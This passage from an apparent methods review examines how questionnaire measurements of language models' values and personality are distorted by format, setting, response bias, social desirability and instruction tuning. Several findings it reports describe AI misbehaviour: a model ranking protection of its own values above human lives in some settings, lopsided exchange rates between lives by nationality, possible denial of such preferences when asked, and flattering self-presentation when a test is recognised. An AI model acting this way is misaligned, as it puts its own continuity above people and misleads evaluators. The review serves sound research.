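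This is a serious problem for studies that report which country a model most resembles, because reversing a scale could change the result. But the answers aren't necessarily random. National averages differ much less than individual people do, so .114 is a demanding standard. People's answers can also change when a survey reverses its options, which this standard doesn't take into account.

Khan and colleagues also tested choices that don't mention values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters from technology job applicants in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then judged 600 pairs of letters, 100 for each of six cultural dimensions, while the researchers changed four features of the task:

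- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether the scale had four, five or six points
- whether the model explained its reasons before rating
- whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Fourteen of the 24 combinations of feature and dimension showed a significant change at the 5% level. The effect sizes are harder to use, because when one condition has more answers than the other, the formula gives a value above zero even if the means are equal. That may be why an effect of .298 was not significant in one comparison while .076 was significant in another.

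Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, which is debatable. The hiring manager in their prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", while the other two roles have no such description. Long-term orientation and avoidance of uncertainty were among the dimensions that changed most with the role, and an employer's focus on progress might well be relevant to both. So some of this apparent instability could be a reasonable response to different information.

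### Profiles that stay recognisable

Scores can change with the format while differences between models persist, as in the security example above. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, with five complete runs in each language. The questionnaires covered personality, moral judgement and social attitudes rather than basic values, but the same design would work equally well for a value questionnaire.

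Runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models. Shao and colleagues also trained standard classifiers to identify the model from its answers. When they trained on four of the five runs and tested on the fifth, the classifiers were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When they trained on one language and tested on the other, the best results were 78% from English to Chinese and 73% from Chinese to English. The cross-language test is more impressive because the classifier can't succeed by matching near-copies of answers to the same prompt.

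The scores still changed with the language. When tested in Chinese, the models tended to score higher on authority, loyalty and purity, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. A researcher could therefore recognise a model from its profile but reach a different conclusion about how much it emphasises fairness, depending on the language used.

Recognising a model is also easier than measuring what it values. The prompt allowed "N/A" for items with no stable equivalent in an AI system, and after up to five attempts 13.3% of the items still had no usable score. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A classifier could identify the model about 67% to 78% of the time from which answers were missing, without using any ratings. A habit of favouring one number would presumably help a classifier too.

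Shao and colleagues tested only a narrow change of wording. Their two English prompts differ mainly in the opening, "You are now completing" versus "Please complete the following", and both tell the model to answer from its "usual stable tendencies". Answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little between the prompts, while those from other models changed more. Provider updates may also have contributed, because the researchers used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June. They didn't reverse the options, which caused problems for the older models in Khan and colleagues' study. The two studies' results are therefore compatible. Testing the newer models with a reversed scale would help show how much of the problem remains.

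### Coherent choices under changes of form

The boldest claim that models have stable values comes from a study of pairwise choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They allowed only the answers A and B, and collected 20 answers for each pair, ten with the outcomes in each order.

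They then fitted a utility to every outcome, which is a score like those in the earlier formula for pairwise choices. In their version, the utility of outcome $i$ varies around a mean $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the probability $p_{ij}$ of choosing outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \Phi(z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means into a probability. If two outcomes have equal means, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The formula can fit well only if the model's choices follow a reasonably consistent order. If a model chooses a kayak over a horse, a horse over a coffee mug and the mug over the kayak, no set of means reproduces all three choices.

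Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities they had fitted to GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92.0% of the time, against 50.3% for a program that chose at random. Circular preferences became rarer in larger models and fell below 1% in the largest. These results are strong evidence that the choices have structure, but they do not show where it comes from, since a model could also be consistent by reporting which outcomes people generally consider better.

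Mazeika and colleagues then repeated the measurement with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, changing the form of the prompt. They translated it into six other languages, altered its punctuation and spelling, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also placed long programming tasks before the question. They report that the utilities measured after each change correlated highly with the original ones.

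In this design, the researchers pooled results from both option orders, so a model that always answered A would choose each outcome in a pair 50% of the time and appear indifferent in the fitted utilities. Pooling keeps a preference for A from being counted as a preference for an outcome, but it also makes position bias look the same as indifference.

The most controversial results are exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$:

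$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two countries have the same slope $a$, then $N_X$ lives in one are worth as much to the model as $N_Y$ lives in the other when

$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X} = e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$$

On this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. But the exponential magnifies small differences. With an invented slope of .2, a gap of only .46 between $b_X$ and $b_Y$ produces a tenfold exchange rate, while the utilities run from about −3 to 3. So a small shift in the utilities can change the exchange rate a lot even if their overall correlation stays high.

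Khan and colleagues' test with a neutral option covers only this result about lives. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pairing of 11 countries, and favoured some countries only when the scale omitted that option. The test isn't an exact replication, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can lean consistently when it has to choose and still report no preference when a neutral answer is available. Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if someone asks directly. The disagreement is about which answer counts as the model's value. For an application that offers a neutral choice, the forced answers are a poor guide to the model's behaviour. They could be more relevant if a system had to rank people for scarce help, although the ranking would depend on more than nationality.

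### The same choices in a different setting

None of Mazeika and colleagues' changes gave the model a reason to answer differently. The programming tasks, for instance, were unrelated to the choice that followed. Trhlik and colleagues made the question part of a larger task. They asked five models to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with a neutral prompt that had no task. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. The researchers also ran both experiments with the original one-token answers and found similar patterns.

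The first experiment measured opinions about countries rather than values. The models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of settings, and found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the settings, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 15 of 60.

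They also ran comparison tests on Llama 3.3 70B, to check whether ordinary prompt changes had the same effect:

| Change | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Temperature had no clear effect, since about 5% of tests come out significant by chance at a 5% threshold. The setting mattered much more than the paraphrases. However, the analysis kept only the choices that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places, about 80% of them. Some of the other 20% must have changed because of sampling noise, but option order probably affects answers more than the paraphrases do.

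The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, sums of money and threats to the model itself. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of .96 between settings. Even so, 60.8% of the outcomes, averaged over the five models, changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of outcome:

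| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank (of 50) | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% |
| Resources and access for AI | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

A correlation of .96 is less reassuring than it sounds because the outcomes are so different. Almost any respondent will rank curing Alzheimer's disease above nuclear war. Let $B$ be the variance between kinds of outcome and $W$ the variance within them. If a new setting preserves the averages for each kind but completely reshuffles the outcomes within it, the expected correlation between the two sets of utilities is still

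$$r = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

When 90% of the variance lies between kinds, the correlation is .90 even if every distinction within a kind has disappeared. Mazeika and colleagues' correlations have the same problem. Their baseline of randomly generated utilities is too easy to beat because it lacks the obvious ordering between kinds as well as the finer ordering within them.

The rankings changed less than in this extreme case. Within the human-life outcomes, the rank correlation between settings averaged .88, although it fell to .42 between the two settings where Qwen3's rankings differed most. Some of the changes affect conclusions about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none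 in the other three settings.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure is weaker evidence than the changes in rank. Noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest, so the factor would be above 1 even if the settings had no effect. Trhlik and colleagues also define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero. This ratio is a different quantity from the number of lives in Mazeika and colleagues' curves and, unlike the ranks, it becomes erratic when the second utility is close to zero.

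Removing the task doesn't give a neutral measurement either, because a bare questionnaire item is itself a setting, and an uncommon one outside research. In the country experiment, all five models favoured richer countries more under the neutral prompt than on average across the settings. In the utility experiment, the neutral prompt produced the second most unusual rankings, after those from the Reddit setting.

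### Rewording and setting as separate tests

A reworded question has the same meaning, so a different answer suggests that the measurement is unreliable. A different answer in a new setting is harder to interpret. Someone who writes a school essay and a Reddit post about the same topic may stress different things in each without being inconsistent, and a model may produce what it predicts the reader wants. Trhlik and colleagues don't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects. But Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, so a researcher who calls a score a value is claiming that it holds across settings as well as rewordings.

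A small calculation shows how easily one kind of stability can pass for the other. Suppose a model's scores on different values have three sources of variance: 1.0 from priorities that hold in every setting, 0.6 from priorities specific to one setting, and 0.1 from the prompt format. If the researcher measures the values twice in the same setting with different formats, the expected correlation is

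$$r_{\text{same setting}} = \frac{1.0+0.6}{1.0+0.6+0.1} \approx .94$$

If the second measurement uses another setting, only the general priorities carry over:

$$r_{\text{new setting}} = \frac{1.0}{1.0+0.6+0.1} \approx .59$$

More paraphrases and repeats would bring the first figure closer to 1 without revealing the problem. Averaging scores over five settings, each with its own format, would raise the expected correlation with an average over five other settings to about .88. But as with the religion question, an average can describe an answer that the model never gives, so a researcher who uses one should also publish the scores for each setting.

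## Separating response bias from the content of an answer

A model can answer consistently because of response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one option whatever the item says. For example, a model that rates nearly every statement 4 or 5 out of 5 will appear sociable on a sociability scale and anxious on an anxiety scale. It will probably give similar ratings if the questionnaire is repeated, so repetition can't reveal the bias.

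### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

Psychologists detect response bias by including both forward-keyed items, where agreeing raises the score on the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where agreeing lowers it. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

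Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a formula. The answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$, on a scale with midpoint $m$, is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so reversing an item flips the effect of the trait but leaves the bias alone. If $F$ is the mean answer to the forward items and $R$ the mean answer to the reverse items, then apart from noise $F = \theta + b$ and $R = 2m - \theta + b$. Solving for the two unknowns gives

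$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

Here are two invented models on a 5-point scale, where $m$ is 3:

| Model | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

With only the forward items, both models would score 4.2 on the trait. The reverse items show that A is barely above the midpoint and answers every item about a point too high.

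Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. A questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reverse items is fully balanced in this sense. The idea also applies to choice tasks, where the risky lottery should be option A in some problems and option B in others.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

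Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. Forty-six models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation. The study also covered risk preferences, but not values.

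The key statistic is the correlation $r$ between $F$ and $R$ across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high $F$ have a low $R$ and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise together and it is positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, and ignoring noise, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

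$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

For neuroticism, $r$ was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number for every item lowers the range for models only to about 78–87%.

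These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 81–90% of any one model's answer is bias. If developers had trained all 56 models to have the same personality, the trait would contribute nothing to the variation, and even small differences in bias would account for all of it. The models did cluster near the midpoint of every trait.

Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each model twice on 14 scales and tasks, once from its forward items and once from its reverse items. The two profiles often differed. Their index of average bias was .48 for open models and .23 for proprietary ones, compared with .09 for an average across thousands of people. Averaging cancels many individual habits, so the human figure understates the bias of a typical individual. Proprietary models had about as much bias as the typical individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness,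 and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25 and was never statistically significant. With 46 models, only a correlation of about .29 or more in magnitude would have been significant, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit from size. The proprietary models were less biased, but there were only ten, and they differ from the open models in much more than size.

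Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, which doesn't look like what psychologists call acquiescence, the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for acquiescence more directly with questions about legal texts, unrelated to values. Five models had to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or answer yes or no to questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

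In English, the five models Braun tested seem to have leaned towards rejecting whatever the question proposed. All five endorsed the first label less often in both yes/no versions of the question than when they saw both labels. GPT-4o chose the first label for 2,129 of 3,394 questions when it saw both. It endorsed that label only 1,249 times in the plain version, where endorsing it meant saying "yes", and 1,476 times in the "disagree" version, where endorsing it meant saying "no". Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, but that preference should have pushed the last figure above 2,129. The double negative in the "disagree" version may also have confused the models. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Researchers therefore have to estimate the direction of the bias for each model and question format, rather than correct every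 model for yes-saying by the same amount.

### Reliability that comes from bias

If a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, response bias raises its apparent reliability. The formula shows why. Before calculating Cronbach's alpha, researchers turn the reverse-keyed answers round so that a high number always means more of the trait. Bias then makes two items with the same key agree, and two items with opposite keys disagree. If the variance of each answer is 1, the correlations are

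$$r_{\text{same key}} = \sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2, \qquad r_{\text{opposite keys}} = \sigma_\theta^2-\sigma_b^2$$

Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in each item, bias for 50% and noise for 40%. Ten forward items then correlate at .6 with one another and have an alpha of .94, which most researchers would call excellent. With five forward and five reverse-scored items, the same respondents would produce an average correlation of .04 and an alpha of .32.

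Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments, each a scale or task measuring one trait, that ranged from entirely forward-keyed to fully balanced. Instruments with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items had a lower average correlation between items. The correlation between these two quantities was −.95 among models and −.41 among people. Models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced instruments, the items were nearly unrelated, and alpha fell as low as −.52 on one behavioural task.

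The result held under ten ways of prompting, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. One of them reversed the answer options for every item, which doesn't help because the options still run in the same order for all items. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the options for only half of the items, but they haven't tested this. It would detect a preference for the number 5 or for the last option in the list, but not a preference for the words "very much like me", which only an item with the opposite meaning can reveal.

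A balanced test with a near-zero alpha may still measure something in individual models, because models with similar traits would produce a low alpha even if each had answered every item faithfully. But the high alphas on forward-keyed tests are no evidence that models have the trait being tested.

### Portrait items and centred scores

Meyer and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend beyond personality and risk. The PVQ looks vulnerable to response bias because it has no reverse-keyed items in the usual sense. Schwartz designed each portrait to describe someone who considers a particular value important, so "like me" always counts in favour of that value. GESIS, a German social science institute, instructs researchers to invert the answers to the 21-item version so that higher numbers mean greater importance, but this applies to every item and doesn't make any of them reverse-keyed.

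A model that rates every portrait highly will get high raw scores on all ten values. If several models differ in how highly they rate portraits overall, the PVQ's alphas calculated across models will be high even if the models have identical priorities. Researchers can reduce the problem by centring each model's answers before calculating alpha.

Centring also removes a constant bias from the value profile, because the bias $b$ raises the score for each value and the overall mean by the same amount:

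$$c_v = (\theta_v + b) - (\bar\theta + b) = \theta_v - \bar\theta$$

Here $\theta_v$ is the importance of value $v$ to the model, and $\bar\theta$ is the average importance of the values, weighted by the number of items measuring each. Centring matters when researchers compare models, for example on how much weight they put on benevolence. Ranking values within one model doesn't require it, because adding the same amount to every value leaves their order unchanged. So the finding that bias dominates the differences between models on personality scales doesn't carry over directly to PVQ rankings.

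Centring works only if the bias shifts every answer by the same amount, and the end of the scale can prevent that. Suppose a model without bias would answer 6 and 5 to two benevolence items, 5 and 5 to two security items, and 3 and 3 to two power items. An upward bias of one point turns these answers into 6 and 6, 6 and 6, and 4 and 4, because the scale stops at 6. Benevolence and security now have the same score, and subtracting a constant from every answer cannot restore the difference between them.

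Centring also does not correct for how widely a model spreads its answers. If one model uses only 3 and 4 and another uses only 1 and 6 for the same order of priorities, their rankings match, but the second model's centred scores are five times as large. Schwartz's preferred correction, which uses the mean rating as a control variable, keeps such differences in spread on the assumption that they reflect how sharply people distinguish among their values. A model's spread may depend more on how it uses numbers.

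Centring can also remove real information. Someone who rates every value as important may care more about having principles. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, tested this idea on 54,673 people in 29 European countries. People with higher mean ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life ($r = .22$) and to feel positive about themselves ($r = .24$). Centring reduced the correlation between valuing self-direction and reporting a sense of direction from .23 to .11.

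Borg and Bardi's evidence is suggestive, but response bias could produce much of it. Someone who tends to choose favourable or agreeing answers would score high on both the values and the questions about well-being. The mean rating predicted how often people attend religious services much less well ($r = .07$), and that question leaves less room for this habit. Their evidence doesn't settle whether researchers should centre ratings. With models, we have even less reason to assume that a high mean reflects strong principles, so it makes sense to publish the mean next to the centred profile and test separately whether the mean predicts anything.

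Centring also affects checks of Schwartz's circle. Because centred scores sum to zero, some values must correlate negatively. Ten unrelated, equally variable values would correlate at −.11 on average after centring. Borg and Bardi found that centred human data fit a perfect circle better than raw data in all six of their samples. A few negative correlations between opposite values are therefore weak evidence that a set of models reproduces the theory. The order of the values around the circle is a better test, since centring alone doesn't put benevolence next to universalism.

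### Answers that look good

Social desirability bias is a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Unlike a preference for high numbers, it depends on what the item means, so reverse-keyed items don't remove it. Suppose a respondent would otherwise answer 3 to both kinds of neuroticism item, but wants to seem calm and shifts each answer by .8 in the flattering direction. Then $F$ falls to 2.2 and $R$ rises to 3.8, and the formulas give a trait score of 2.2 instead of 3 and a bias of zero. Meyer and colleagues accept that their method counts social desirability as part of the trait, so their finding that bias dominates doesn't cover flattering answers.

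Centring fails for the same reason. Let $s_v$ be how flattering it is to claim value $v$, and let $\lambda$ be how strongly the model responds to this. The centred score becomes

$$c_v = (\theta_v - \bar\theta) + \lambda(s_v - \bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of $s_v$. A model that gives benevolence and power equal weight could end up with a high score for benevolence and a low one for power, and would look like a model with generous priorities. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models avoid claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, in direct self-reports but express them in indirect prompts that supply a context. That fits social desirability bias, though the indirect prompts may also have changed the question.

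The best-known measurements of the effect concern personality and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues varied the number of items in each prompt. Going from one item to 20 moved GPT-4's scores by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations in the flattering direction. With ten items, the shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize a personality test from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once.

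Reverse-keying all the items reduced GPT-4's shift to .54 standard deviations. If the model had only moved towards higher numbers as the batches grew, reversing the items should have reversed the shift, so response bias does not fully explain it.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) used the same comparison with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models from 2024 answered as "a random member of the public", 100 times in each condition. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, showing all the items together produced significantly healthier answers. GPT-4o's anxiety score, for example, fell from 13.0 to 7.6 out of 21. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini's answers indicated clearly more drinking when it was shown the whole alcohol questionnaire.

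But the shift toward healthier answers also brought the model closer to the population average for the relevant questionnaire in all 14 cases. For the anxiety questionnaire, the published average is about 3. O'Malley gives these averages only as rough reference points. Still, a model that recognised the questionnaire and imitated an ordinary person would have shifted in the same direction as one biased toward socially desirable answers.

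Comparing single-item answers with answers to the full questionnaire has a weakness, because the single-item answers aren't necessarily the honest ones. In Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4's single-item personality scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.64 on a 5-point scale, close to the midpoint on every trait. O'Malley suggests that some single-item answers on anxiety and depression may reflect a tendency to pick a middle option when there is little context. Adding items may then give the model enough context to start responding to the content. A higher benevolence score on the full version of a value questionnaire could therefore come from the model presenting itself favourably, a clearer idea of what the items mean, or both.

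A third design varies the instruction and keeps the items the same. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada and colleagues had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 invented personalities. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The researchers presented the same 60 statements both singly and in pairs matched for how flattering they were. For each pair, the model judged which statement was more accurate and by how much.

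With separate ratings, the instruction to impress produced a significant shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the matched pairs, it did so in only 4. Like the task of earning a target score on the PVQ, this test shows what models can do when asked, so it doesn't measure how much they exaggerate their good qualities without such an instruction.

The matched pairs also measured the invented personalities somewhat less accurately than the ratings did, although the correlation between intended and measured scores was still .50 or above for most models. This may be partly because there were only 30 comparisons, compared with 60 ratings.

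Matching would be harder for values than for personality, because some values are inherently unflattering. One PVQ portrait describes a man who wants "a lot of money and expensive things", and few benevolence portraits would make a respondent look as bad. A researcher could replace the money portrait with one that shows a more admirable form of power, such as taking charge in an emergency. The pair would then be more closely matched, but a model could score high on power without claiming to want money or status.

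## What instruction tuning does to questionnaire answers

To measure the effect of instruction tuning, researchers give the same questionnaire items, scored the same way, to a base model and the tuned model its developer built from it. Comparing unrelated models would mix the effect of tuning with differences in size and original training text. Even a matched pair shows only the combined effect of everything the developer did after finishing the base model, so researchers usually can't use it to separate the effect of supervised examples from that of preference training.

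Base and tuned models are also hard to test in the same way, because a base model may not treat a questionnaire as a request to answer. Song and colleagues gave both kinds of model plain text and measured the probability of each numbered option. This equalises the scoring, but the tuned model's input then lacks the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. For the four tuned models they compared with base versions, value profiles from this method correlated at .54 to .98 with profiles from ordinary written answers. So for at least one model, this method gives a rather different profile from ordinary prompting.

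*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study of economic opinions, took the opposite approach. It gave base models an interview transcript to continue and told tuned models to play a survey participant. Each model got a prompt it could handle, but the difference in prompts may explain part of the difference in answers.

If a tuned model answers items about the same value more consistently than its base model did, tuning may have given it firmer values, or it may have made the model better at recognising what an item is about and giving the answer that suits an assistant. We could learn much more about the model's other writing from a questionnaire in the first case than in the second.

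### Early comparisons of opinions

An influential early comparison measured opinions rather than basic values. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They read the first-token probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered options, their alignment score is

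$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution of answers into the other. For example, if 40% of the probability has to move by one option, the distance is .4. The score is 1 for identical distributions, and the researchers average it over all the questions.

These are the scores for OpenAI's davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback:

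| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | .772 | .661 |
| Very liberal | .768 | .711 |
| Income under $30,000 | .801 | .692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | .777 | .708 |

The base model was closer to poor Americans than to rich ones, and about equally close to the two political extremes. The tuned model was further from all four groups, including liberals, than the base model was, but it was closer to liberals than to conservatives and closer to the rich than to the poor.

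Much of the overall fall probably comes from the tuned model's greater confidence, as it typically put over 99% of its probability on one option. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of two options. A model that gives this option a probability of 60% has an alignment of 1, and a model that gives it 100% has an alignment of 0.6, although both favour the same answer as the group. Confidence doesn't explain the whole fall, because Santurkar and colleagues found that the tuned model's answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates in particular.

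The study couldn't identify which part of the training caused the shift. The developers had published little about how they trained these models, so davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than their tuning. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the same groups as the base models, which suggests that human feedback doesn't always cause this shift.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, then argued that the order of the options could explain much of the pattern. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to ask people about such things as their sex, income and health insurance. They averaged each model's first-token probabilities over different orders of the options and measured how evenly the result was spread. For $k$ options with probabilities $p_i$,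 the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. Among Americans, it is close to 1 for the question about sex and much lower for the question about giving birth in the past year, because most people answer "no". For the base models, the entropy was close to 1 whatever the question. The content of the questions therefore had almost no effect on the averaged answers.

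The entropy of the tuned models' answers varied much more from question to question, but most of their answers were no closer to the census. Even the answers of GPT-4, the model most similar to Americans, were closer to the census than to an even spread across the options on only 6 of the 25 questions. The preference for the letter A was about as strong after tuning as before.

A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly divided. In the Pew surveys, the most evenly divided groups by income, ideology and religion were low-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents, the same groups that the base models had seemed to represent best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after tuning could also be an artefact of response biases.

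This criticism is convincing for the base models but less so for the tuned ones. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. Census questions are also poorly suited to testing models, which have no sex or income to report. Averaging over option orders makes position bias look like indifference, as it does in Mazeika and colleagues' pooled choices. Still, the greater variation among tuned models suggests that tuning made the content of a question matter more.

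### Reliability and validity after tuning

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, found stronger evidence that test scores were reliable and valid for larger and instruction-tuned models. They measured personality, not values. They gave 18 models a 300-item inventory, a 44-item inventory covering the same five traits, and 11 related tests, with each item in a separate prompt. To score each item, they compared the probabilities of the possible ratings.

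They needed variation between respondents for their statistics, so they combined 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions, which produced 1,250 versions of each test. One biography describes a person who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They could then check whether a combination that produced a high agreeableness score on the long inventory also did so on the short one, and whether that correlation was clearly stronger than the correlations between different traits.

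However, the prompt instructed the model to match its answers to the biography. A model that follows this instruction well may give the shelter worker high agreeableness scores on both inventories, which raises the correlation between them. If a model ignores the biographies, its answers vary little in any meaningful way, so it does badly on the same statistics even if those answers are perfectly steady. Tuned models may therefore get better results because they play the described people more coherently. Serapio-García and colleagues call the measured personality "synthetic", but their design can't separate a trait of the model from its ability to follow a description. Response bias can also inflate reliability, as the comparison of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items showed.

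### Scores that cluster by value

Song and colleagues tested more directly what tuning changes in a value questionnaire. They measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depends on which value an item targets. The measure is eta-squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_v n_v(\bar{x}_v-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_v\sum_i(x_{vi}-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_{vi}$ is the answer to item $i$ for value $v$, $n_v$ is the number of items for that value, $\bar{x}_v$ is the mean answer to those items and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the answers. If a model answers 6 and 5 to two benevolence items, and 2 and 1 to two power items, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is 17, so the value an item targets accounts for 94% of the variation in the answers. If the answers were 6 and 1 for benevolence and 5 and 2 for power, both means would be 3.5 and $\eta^2$ would be 0.

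With 40 items and ten values, random answers give an expected $\eta^2$ of 9/39, or .231, because a few items for each value will agree by luck. The eight tuned models in the main study averaged .526 on the 40-item PVQ, although GPT-OSS-20B got only .200. A high $\eta^2$ means that a model gives similar answers to items for the same value and different answers across values. It doesn't show which values the model ranks highest, or why.

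One possible reason is that the wording of the items reveals what they measure. Song and colleagues call such wording a construct cue. They showed the models each item with the definition of a value and asked whether the item measured it. The models' average F1 score was .69 for the 40-item PVQ and .09 for the Value Portrait replies, for which the test also included personality traits.

They then rewrote all 40 items to make the cues less obvious. One benevolence item describes people who find it very important to help those around them. The rewritten version describes people whose friends call them first when moving house or stranded at an airport. A conformity item about always following rules became a description of people who wait at a red light at an empty junction at 3 a.m.

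For the main comparison, the researchers gave both sets of items to four base models and their tuned versions. These are the values of $\eta^2$:

| Model | Original, base | Original, tuned | Rewritten, base | Rewritten, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .485 | .642 | .476 | .367 |
| Gemma3-4B | .194 | .523 | .457 | .546 |
| Gemma3-27B | .490 | .748 | .463 | .449 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .499 | .540 | .417 | .425 |
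| Average | .417 | .613 | .453 | .447 |

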